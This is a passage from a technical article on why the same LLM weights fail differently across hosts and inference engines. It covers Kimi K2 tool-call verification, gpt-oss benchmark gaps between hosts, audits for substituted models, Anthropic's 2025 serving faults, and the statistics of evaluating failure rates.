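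These visible failure rates are evidence against the claim that hosted services routinely hide loops. Nearly all the hosted loops consisted of digits, and the study counted a loop only if the repeated stretch was longer than 500 tokens. A simple program can detect that from the output alone, so either the providers weren't checking for it or they delivered the output anyway. Sentence loops were much rarer, at 1.4% or less for every hosted model except MiMo-V2-Flash with thinking. Better models could explain this, and so could a check that catches repeated sentences but not repeated digits.

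OpenAI documents retries for its hosted Whisper service, but there is only indirect evidence that hosted language models are checked for loops. Cardoso and colleagues list automatic retries and live detection of repetition among the safeguards that production systems can use, but they don't say which providers use them.

Providers have a financial reason to stop loops. If 1% of answers loop up to a limit of 30,000 tokens and the rest average 500, the loops account for 38% of all tokens generated. Cardoso and colleagues found that a single looping request can nearly double the computing time for a group of requests, because it occupies memory that the server could use for others.

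It is fairly simple to stop a verbatim loop soon after it starts, but harder to predict one. Duan and colleagues built a detector that monitors a model's internal state for signs of an approaching loop. For the 14B DeepSeek model, it gave early warning of 76% of sentence loops, with false alarms on 28% of normal answers. If 5% of answers looped, only one warning in eight would be correct, so a service that acted on every warning would interrupt many good answers.

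A hosted service can also hide loops in the reasoning more easily than loops in the answer. It can't take back repeated sentences once it has sent them to the user's screen. If it keeps the reasoning private, it could stop a loop there and start again, and the user would notice only a longer wait.

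## Kimi K2 and gpt-oss on different hosts

When several companies host the same open-weight model, the weights are nearly the same and only the host differs. The best-documented examples are Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. In one test, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on a standard vLLM installation running the published weights.

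### Tool calls and schemas

A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something. The developer sends the model a list of tools with the user's message, and each tool has a schema that lists its accepted and required arguments. In an example from Mistral AI's documentation, a tool called `calculator` requires one text argument, `operation`. When a user asks "What's 2+2?", the model writes the tool's name and the argument `"operation": "2+2"`. The developer's software runs the calculation and returns 4, and the model writes its answer.

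The model may call a tool when it should answer, or answer when it should call a tool. It may also name a tool that isn't on the list, leave out `operation`, or send a number where the schema requires text. A missing quotation mark that a reader could ignore will probably make a program reject the whole call. Small failure rates matter for agents, programs in which a model calls tools repeatedly to complete a long task. If 2% of calls fail independently, a 50-call task has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

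### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and customers had no easy way to check for this, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The company therefore published the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test that sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, offers a version for the later K2 Thinking model that uses 2,000 requests, half of the full set.

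The verifier measures schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that pass validation, and trigger similarity, which shows whether a host calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot does. Let $P$ be the share of the host's calls that match a call by Moonshot's service, and $R$ the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matches. Trigger similarity is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

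Even a perfect copy of Moonshot's service could score below 100%, because random sampling can change whether the model calls a tool. Suppose the model always calls one on 1,100 requests and calls one half the time on another 400. Two runs would each contain about 1,300 calls, but only about 1,200 would be on the same requests, for a score of 92%. A host's score is therefore hard to interpret without the score that Moonshot's service gets against itself.

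vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the verifier on a self-hosted copy of Kimi K2 and then repaired the setup with Moonshot's help.

| Setup | Tool calls | Failed validation | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, before repairs | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

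The last row comes from the results table, while the text of the same post gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors. By either count, the repairs more than quadrupled the number of valid calls without changing the weights. The repaired setup had a trigger similarity of 83.6%.

Moonshot also cites a test by Andon Labs, an evaluation company, in which the official service did much better at tool calls. Moonshot benefits from such results because it sells that service, but the vLLM case shows that large differences can have ordinary technical causes.

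### A missing marker and a strict parser

Most of the lost calls came from the template. Kimi K2's prompt has to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a template option adds that marker. For security, vLLM passes on only the template options that a model's code names explicitly. Kimi's code accepted this option through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it and the prompt ended with the user's message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to vLLM as finished text, which fixed most of the failures.

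A smaller fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls, where the text of an earlier message was sometimes empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, but Kimi's template expected plain text and inserted the list into the prompt as code.

vLLM's parser also discarded calls that were otherwise valid. Kimi K2 labels each call in a form such as `functions.search:2`. If the conversation history came from another system with labels like `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote `search:2`. The parser rejected these calls because their labels had no full stop. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old labels in the correct form before passing them to the model.

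A user could mistake these faults for an unreliable model, because one conversation works and the next fails depending on whether an earlier message was empty or where its labels came from. Retrying would help much less than it does with random failures, because a new seed doesn't repair a malformed prompt.

### What guided decoding hides

After the repairs, 24% of the calls on vLLM still failed validation, compared with none on Moonshot's service. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool from earlier in the conversation, such as an image generator, that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses guided decoding to block tokens that don't match an available tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, and the two teams were working to add one.

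Suppose a request offers `search` and `weather`, but the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the unavailable `img_gen`, 0.3 to `search` and 0.1 to `weather`. Without guided decoding, 60% of attempts name an unavailable tool. Guided decoding changes the probabilities to 0.75 for `search` and 0.25 for `weather`, so every call passes validation. But if the user wanted a picture, all these calls are wrong, and the developer no longer gets an error message showing the problem.

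This is a documented case of a hosted service hiding failures that the bare weights produce. The Enforcer requires no retry, so response times wouldn't reveal it. The 24% is only a rough estimate of what the Enforcer hides, since some of the remaining errors may come from other faults in the vLLM setup. A comparison on Moonshot's own servers with the Enforcer on and off would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

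A perfect schema score is therefore weak evidence about the weights. A host with damaged weights could get one by using guided decoding, and a host with intact weights could fail without it. Trigger similarity helps somewhat, because a damaged model may call tools at the wrong times even if every call is valid, but it doesn't check whether the arguments make sense.

Guided decoding is also limited to the rules that the host's software supports. In the forum thread *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, Moonshot fixes a customer-reported fault in its handling of tool definitions and explains that it supports only part of JSON Schema. It offers a program that checks whether a schema stays within those limits.

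### Later versions of the verifier

The verifier has since grown beyond tool calls. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the Kimi K2.6 model, explains that many complaints about low scores came from wrong decoding settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature and top-p for reasoning mode in its own service. Other differences between its service and third-party hosts remained, so it expanded the test to six checks:

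| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Parameter test | A host that doesn't enforce the required settings |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Faults in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults or damage from low precision that appear only in long outputs |
| K2VV ToolCall | Missed, unnecessary or invalid tool calls |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks |

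A host has to pass the parameter test before the other tests begin. The official service averaged 98.4% on AIME 2025 over 32 attempts, which gives other hosts a target. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot hasn't released its SWE-Bench setup. It gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it plans to publish a leaderboard of their results.

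A correct setup may still fail a benchmark because of a default setting. *The Benchmark Gap*, the host Fireworks AI's account of preparing Kimi K2.5, notes that the original SWE-bench software doesn't set a maximum output length, and that hosts have different defaults. If one host stops at 8,000 tokens and another at 32,000, a solution that needs 10,000 will fail only on the first. Fireworks raised its own default to 32,000.

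vLLM's *Kimi K3* warns that this newer model still sometimes writes a tool call in a form that its own parser doesn't expect. Hosts don't always differ noticeably. *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents* (Wang, 2026) compared the two hosts on web-design tasks and found a difference of −0.004 in how closely the results matched the target designs, with a 95% interval from −0.058 to 0.054. Fireworks started answering sooner, after 1.42 seconds compared with 3.17 for Moonshot.

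### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Within a week, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested it on different hosts with the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The company ran the set 32 times per host at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model reason for longer. Willison (2025) reports the first results and an update from 20 August in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

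| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex AI | Not listed | 83.3% |

Willison describes these scores as averages, but the chart labels them as medians, so each corresponds to a whole number of problems. The typical run on the leading hosts solved 28 of the 30 problems, while the typical run on Azure solved 24. With 32 runs per host, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of four problems. The medians could hide smaller differences, since two hosts that average 27.8 and 28.2 would probably both have a median of 28.

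Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium for every request. A Microsoft employee confirmed the cause and said the company had fixed it. Customers would have had trouble noticing the fault because the service returned fluent, mostly correct answers without an error code. Only a comparison with other hosts revealed that it was solving fewer problems than it should.

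CompactifAI compresses models heavily, so its score doesn't come from the same weights. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's result.

### OpenAI's instructions for hosts

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains three features of the models that hosts can get wrong. The first is the harmony prompt format, because a wrongly formatted prompt can cause errors that build on each other. The second is that the models can call tools in the middle of their reasoning. The host has to return that reasoning to the developer, who sends it back with the tool's result, or the model has to continue without it. The third is the format of the weights. OpenAI published most of them in MXFP4, which uses about four bits per number, and existing software needed changes to run it.

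OpenAI supplies a script that makes a series of tool-calling requests. A host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures. Pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all of them to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = s^k$$

If a host succeeds on 95% of attempts, its pass@5 is practically 100%, but its pass^5 is only 77%. To reach 90% on pass^5, it needs to succeed on about 98% of attempts. Random failures therefore lower pass^k noticeably but barely affect pass@k.

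OpenAI calls the script a smoke test, a quick check for major faults. It also recommends running benchmarks and comparing the scores with its published results. The benchmarks matter for faults like Azure's, because a model at medium effort could probably still make simple tool calls correctly. OpenAI's own benchmark checks used 16 attempts per AIME problem.

### Five engines with the same weights

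Hosts differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely identifies a cause. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports a controlled test of inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its output. The researchers compared five engines with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts, numerical format and graphics processor the same. They also used greedy decoding, processed one request at a time and repeated every test with twelve seeds.

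The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Same model, GPQA | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 33.3% | 90.8% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 31.8% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 35.9% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 27.3% | 90.8% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 31.3% | 90.5% |
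| vLLM | 78.3% | 33.8% | 90.5% |

The largest gap, 16.6 points, came mainly from Ollama's defaults. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had already applied the template and configured Ollama to leave the text unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and switching that off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use that marker, hardly varied between engines.

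The same penalty may have prevented some loops. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's answers averaged over 9,000 fewer tokens on Ollama than on the reference. Pipis and colleagues found that this model looped in 49% of attempts at AIME problems under greedy decoding, so many of the missing tokens could be repetitions. If so, Ollama produced fewer loops but more wrong answers, and comparing loop rates alone would have made it look better than the reference.

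Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and settings, because rounding depends on the order of additions. Suppose a computer that keeps four significant digits adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,001. Batching can change this order, and so can prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. A long answer contains many near ties between tokens, so tiny differences can lead to a different solution.

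Rounding does not consistently raise or lower scores. Switching off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points (seven questions) on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points (one question) on llama.cpp. LMDeploy chose arbitrarily between tokens that tied exactly, but correcting this lowered its score by 3.54 points. An engine that scores higher on one test is therefore not necessarily more accurate in general.

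Most engines got the same score on each of these benchmarks with all twelve seeds, so many of the failures an engine added would recur on every attempt with that engine. A user who switched engines might still think they were random. The controlled setup leaves out much of what varies in a live service. Scores on vLLM and SGLang shifted slightly with four requests per batch instead of one, and a busy host's batches change constantly.

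### Low precision as a suspect

Customers who get poor results from a host often suspect quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Quantization can make answers worse, but it doesn't always. CompactifAI's score shows how much a heavily compressed model may lose. However, in a comparison of DeepSeek V3.1 hosts reported in *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), DeepInfra was the only host using a four-bit format, and its scores were still competitive. The original format of gpt-oss is also four-bit.

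The gaps between gpt-oss hosts also narrowed between August and September 2025. Clark, who works at OpenRouter, attributes this to hosts correcting their software after a release. He also says that none of them has deliberately lowered quality, a claim that warrants some caution because OpenRouter's business depends on these hosts. But faults that disappear within weeks are more consistent with software errors than with a deliberate choice to save money.

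Benchmarks may understate the differences that remain. OpenRouter checks whether each tool call that passes through its service is valid JSON, names an available tool and fits that tool's schema. Across billions of calls, hosts differed much more than standard benchmarks suggested, both in how accurate the calls were and in how often models made them. OpenRouter used this data to create "exacto" endpoints, which send requests only to hosts with good records on tool calls. Developers who use these endpoints see fewer failures without any improvement to the model or any retries.

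### Testing a host against a reference

Since benchmarks are slow and can miss subtle changes, researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a host's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, sent twelve fixed prompts to each host 50 times and counted which short answers came back. They compared the frequencies with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's official service, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

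$$D = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the host's share of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the official probability. $D$ is zero when the two match for every answer. If the official model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the host does so 73% of the time, $D$ is about 0.12. If the host answers "yes" 47% of the time, $D$ is about 0.57.

Those values span the range that Wu and colleagues measured. The official service scored −0.0007 against itself (a correction for chance can push scores below zero), while six third-party hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57. DeepInfra had the lowest score of the six despite using an eight-bit format, which is more evidence that precision alone doesn't explain the differences. All six differed from the official service by more than chance would explain. But the test can't identify whether the cause was a different model version, lower precision or another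 setting, and it doesn't measure whether the answers were worse. The scores had little connection with accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, which competes with several of the hosts in cloud computing.

Wu and colleagues also looked for occasional large deviations that an average would hide. They generated 20 long sequences on each host and measured how far each differed from the official model's predictions. DigitalOcean had the largest deviations. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, fell from 82.6% in the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6% in the quarter with the most. Occasional faults would do more harm in long tasks, but long tasks are also harder for any model. The gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison host also didn't grow steadily with output length, so the link between the deviations and the falling pass rate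 is tentative.

#### Separating ordinary settings from a swapped model

A test that flags every difference would accuse honest hosts, which choose their own temperatures, penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish such choices from a host that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is:

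$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprise $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model assigns to token $t$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution for that token. If the claimed model generated the answer, $z$ should usually be close to zero.

An unusual temperature shifts all of a host's answers, whereas a substitute model affects only some of them. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In theory, about 0.1% of answers from the correct model score that high. Real hosts don't match the theory exactly, so the auditor sets the acceptable share by generating answers locally with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

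With 200 requests per audit, the method wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it in at least 69% of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations tested. It never detected one very similar substitute, Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform, when that model replaced a tenth of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings. The label "honest" rests on the hosts' documentation and a short test of their settings, so the 26 endpoints could include one whose host was cheating carefully.

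A model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, and it passed the audit only because the auditors had counted such penalties as legitimate settings. Plain weights with default settings are therefore not always the right standard, even for a developer's own endpoint.

Other methods don't need the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) repeats five simple multiple-choice questions, 250 requests in total, and compares the pattern of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks, assuming that a host's hidden instructions will change the model's wording more than its choice of tool. Both methods can check a company that resells access to a closed model. But any of these tests can fail if the host recognises the test questions and sends only those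 to the genuine model.

These tests also check for departures from the reference, not for retries, so a host that replaced a few broken answers with good ones from the same model would probably pass.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Outsiders can't compare a closed model's official service with its weights, so they depend on what the provider discloses. Anthropic's account of the three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 is unusually detailed.

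| Fault | Models affected | Period | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely tokens given high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 12 September | Not given |

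The wrong servers were ones Anthropic had set up for requests of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to them. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. At a constant, independent rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected. The same fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and under 0.0004% on Google's, so how often customers encountered it depended heavily on the host.

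Claude calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

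In the parcel example at temperature 1, dropping "Monday" would give "Tuesday" a probability of 73.1% and raise the faulty second "on" from 9.0% to 26.9%. Because the bug depended on batch size, the number of other people's requests the server was processing could affect whether a user got a bad token.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on scores would also have been hard to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those produce a wrong answer, a model that normally scores 80% on 1,000 questions loses about three correct answers. Chance alone moves such a score by about 13 answers in either direction. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The third fault's behavior even changed with unrelated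 details, such as whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and added a test for unexpected characters before it deploys new software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which could reveal routing faults that tests before release can't.

Faults can also arise in the product around a hosted model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three in spring 2026 that did not affect its API. The company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, much as Azure's software had done by accident with gpt-oss. It also added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced quality by 3% in one later evaluation. The third fault was a bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug cleared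 the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle and an unrelated change suppressed it in most of the company's tests.

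## How to evaluate an open model release

The same weights can produce valid tool calls on one host and broken ones on another, so an open model has no single failure rate. A tester first has to decide whether to run the weights exactly as the developer ships them, the weights with added checks and retries, or a hosted service on a particular date, because each gives a different failure rate.

### Three objects to test

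| Object | What the tester fixes | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as shipped, one attempt | Weights file, template, default decoding settings, software versions, seeds | Every generation, good or bad |
| Weights with checks | All of the above, plus the check, its threshold and the maximum number of attempts | Good outputs, faulty outputs and requests that end with no output |
| Hosted endpoint | Model name, region, request settings, dates | The same outcomes, with error codes and refusals listed separately |

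The tester should measure the single-attempt failure rate at the developer's default settings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, shows that lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can make the average score less precise. Suppose a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating each question then no longer makes the average more precise.

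Testing the model with an automatic check and retries may not require new generations. If the tester has saved five attempts per prompt, a script can apply the check to the first, move on to the second if the check rejects it, and so on. This gives the visible failure rate for any limit of up to five attempts, including the effect of inputs that fail repeatedly, which the simple retry formula leaves out. People or a different recogniser should grade the delivered outputs, because the check can't be used to find its own mistakes.

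A hosted endpoint can change on any day, so the tester should date the results and spread the requests over several days. During Anthropic's routing fault of 2025, two tests in the same month could have given very different results. Testing software may automatically resend failed requests, which hides some of the errors, so the tester has to turn this off. If the host claims to run open weights, the tester can check that claim with the verification tools for hosts.

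All three objects should get the same prompts. Some prompts should reflect the model's intended use, and others should be inputs known to cause failures, such as very short inputs, repeated words with matched controls, or silence for a transcription model. The tester should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined average depends largely on the mix of prompts. QwQ-32B, for example, rarely looped on contest mathematics but often did on problems designed to provoke loops.

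### Bare weights against a finished service

Users often compare a downloaded model with a hosted service. For example, they hear a downloaded speech model skip a line and notice that a hosted voice reads the same text correctly. This can mislead them about the models themselves. Suppose that both models fail on 5% of attempts, but the hosted service uses the check from the earlier retry example. The hosted model then appears to fail less than one-ninth as often, although the two models are equally good. Software can also make weights look worse than they are, as Ollama's default repetition penalty did with a DeepSeek model.

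Many users choose between a subscription to a finished service and a free download of bare weights, and they may not have the time or skill to build anything around the weights. The difference in reliability affects them whatever causes it.

Buyers can make a better-informed choice if they also test the open weights with output checks and retries. Asaria and colleagues needed only one retry and free speech-recognition software to remove Llasa-1B's catastrophic failures on their ordinary sentences. A buyer who compares only the bare weights with the hosted service might pay for reliability that a short script could provide. If the service still performs better than the checked weights, the cause may be better weights, better serving software or a better check, and outsiders usually can't separate these. Comparing the bare weights directly with the service is fair as long as the conclusion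 is limited to the two products and doesn't extend to the underlying models.

Testers should also make the same number of attempts with open and hosted models. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the evaluation of StarCoder, an open programming model, used 200 samples per problem for open models but only 20 for models behind an API. This difference doesn't bias the average score, but it affects a search for rare failures. If a fault occurs in 1% of attempts, 200 samples will contain at least one example 87% of the time, and 20 samples only 18% of the time. A list of the worst outputs would then make the open models look worse just because they were sampled more often.

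### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a developer generates 300 recordings and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the recordings are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of recordings tested gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 recordings without a failure. After only 300, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 faulty recordings a day for a company that makes 100,000.

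The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here. It calculates a standard error from the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of generations $n$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When a test finds no failures, the normal-approximation formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With three failures in 300 trials, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. An exact binomial method gives 0.2% to 2.9%.

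Miller recommends calculating standard errors using the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this approach for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The warning should also apply to larger tests when failures are rare, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of failures as well as the number of generations. The approach is much safer for average scores on thousands of questions.

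### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

OpenAI's test for gpt-oss hosts uses pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If a model succeeds on 95% of independent attempts, its pass^8 is about 66%, while its pass@8 is almost 100%.

Programmers were the first to adopt pass@k, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used for generated programs, where automated tests can pick out a working solution. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to get it right every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because errors can build up over its long conversations.

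If a tester runs a prompt $n$ times and $c$ attempts succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is one minus the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures, and pass^$k$ is the share that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 97.8% and pass^2 is 62.2%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives a slightly higher pass^2 of 64%. On average, this shortcut overstates a model's consistency.

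The attempts have to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes testers who treat the test cases for a single program as independent attempts. Someone testing speech would make the same mistake by counting ten sentences from one recording as ten attempts. Results also depend on the definition of success. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, passes a conversation only if it includes every required tool call with the right arguments and every tool output matches.

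The final figures are averages over all prompts, and comparing them can show whether failures are random. All three models in this table succeed on 95% of attempts:

| Pattern of failures | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 95% of the time | 66% | 100% |
| 90% of prompts always succeed, 10% succeed half the time | 90% | 99.96% |
| 95% of prompts always succeed, 5% never do | 95% | 95% |

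Retrying removes nearly all of a model's failures if they occur at random across tasks, but none if the model always fails the same tasks. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a release reports only average success. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scores 67.8% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, based on single attempts. Its pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed, could be anywhere from 21%, if the model is equally likely to succeed on every task, to 67.8%, if it always passes or always fails each task.

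The right measure depends on how the outputs will be used. A musician who generates eight songs and keeps one needs pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a company lets an agent make eight bookings without supervision, every booking has to be right, so the relevant measure is pass^8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed.

### Several seeds for each prompt

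Running several seeds per prompt shows which failures are random, but it provides less information about the average than the number of generations suggests. If one reading of a difficult text fails, another reading of the same text is also more likely to fail. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for tests of language models:

$$D = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

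Here $m$ is the number of seeds per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two generations from the same prompt. With 100 prompts, five seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 3, so the 500 generations carry as much information about the average as 167 independent ones. If 5% of them fail, the margin of error is about ±3.3 percentage points, compared with ±1.9 if all 500 generations were independent.

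| Prompts | Seeds each | Generations | Equivalent independent generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 333 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 38 |

If failures across seeds on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 prompts provide no more information about the failure rate than 200 independent generations, however many seeds the tester runs. The correlation can be higher, as in Koenecke and colleagues' two runs of Whisper, where it was about 0.8 because mostly the same segments failed both times.

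A sensible compromise is to run many prompts with two seeds each, then run extra seeds on the prompts that failed. The extra runs show whether those failures are random, but the average must exclude them because they cover only prompts that had already failed.

Miller advises calculating the standard error from one average score per prompt instead of pooling all the answers. Pooling also understates the standard error when different prompts are related. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction. Asaria and colleagues tested Llasa-1B on 26 difficult texts, which is below that minimum.

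Using the same prompts for every system also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two failure rates each have a standard error of 1.7 points. With different prompts, the standard error of the gap between them is 2.4 points. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, it falls to 1.7 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two systems. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for these calculations and notes that two scores from the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

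### What a release should report

A release should state how many generations the developers made, how many they discarded and why. It should also report the results with the discarded generations included. Borodin and colleagues did this in their study of repeated words, so readers could see that the gap shrank but stayed large.

An evaluation should count failures by type and severity, because an average word error rate doesn't show whether the errors are small slips spread across many recordings or a few transcripts full of nonsense. It also counts a wrong dose in a medical transcript the same as a missing "um", though the wrong dose is much more serious. Running each prompt with several seeds and reporting the worst output gives a better idea of what an unlucky user will get, and publishing samples lets others judge how bad that output is.

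Recording settings and software versions makes a result repeatable and can help to diagnose faults. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b reports AIME 2025 scores of 50.4% at low reasoning effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Microsoft Azure's typical run, which was supposed to use high effort, scored 80.0%, the same as the published score for medium. Azure's software was in fact using medium effort.

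If a program or another model does the grading, the developers should report how often it agrees with people, and on what kinds of output. They should include rejected attempts when they report cost and delay. If each attempt costs 2 cents and 80% pass the check, each delivered output costs an average of 2.5 cents. The average delay doesn't show how much retries slow some requests, so the developers should also report the delay for the slowest 1%.

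### Two speech releases against the list

Fish Audio (2026) published a technical report alongside the weights of S2, a speech model based on Qwen3-4B. In July 2026, NVIDIA updated its model card for MagpieTTS, a smaller speech model for 12 languages, to cover a new version. Both documents give average error rates on several test sets but leave out much of what a user would need to predict random failures.

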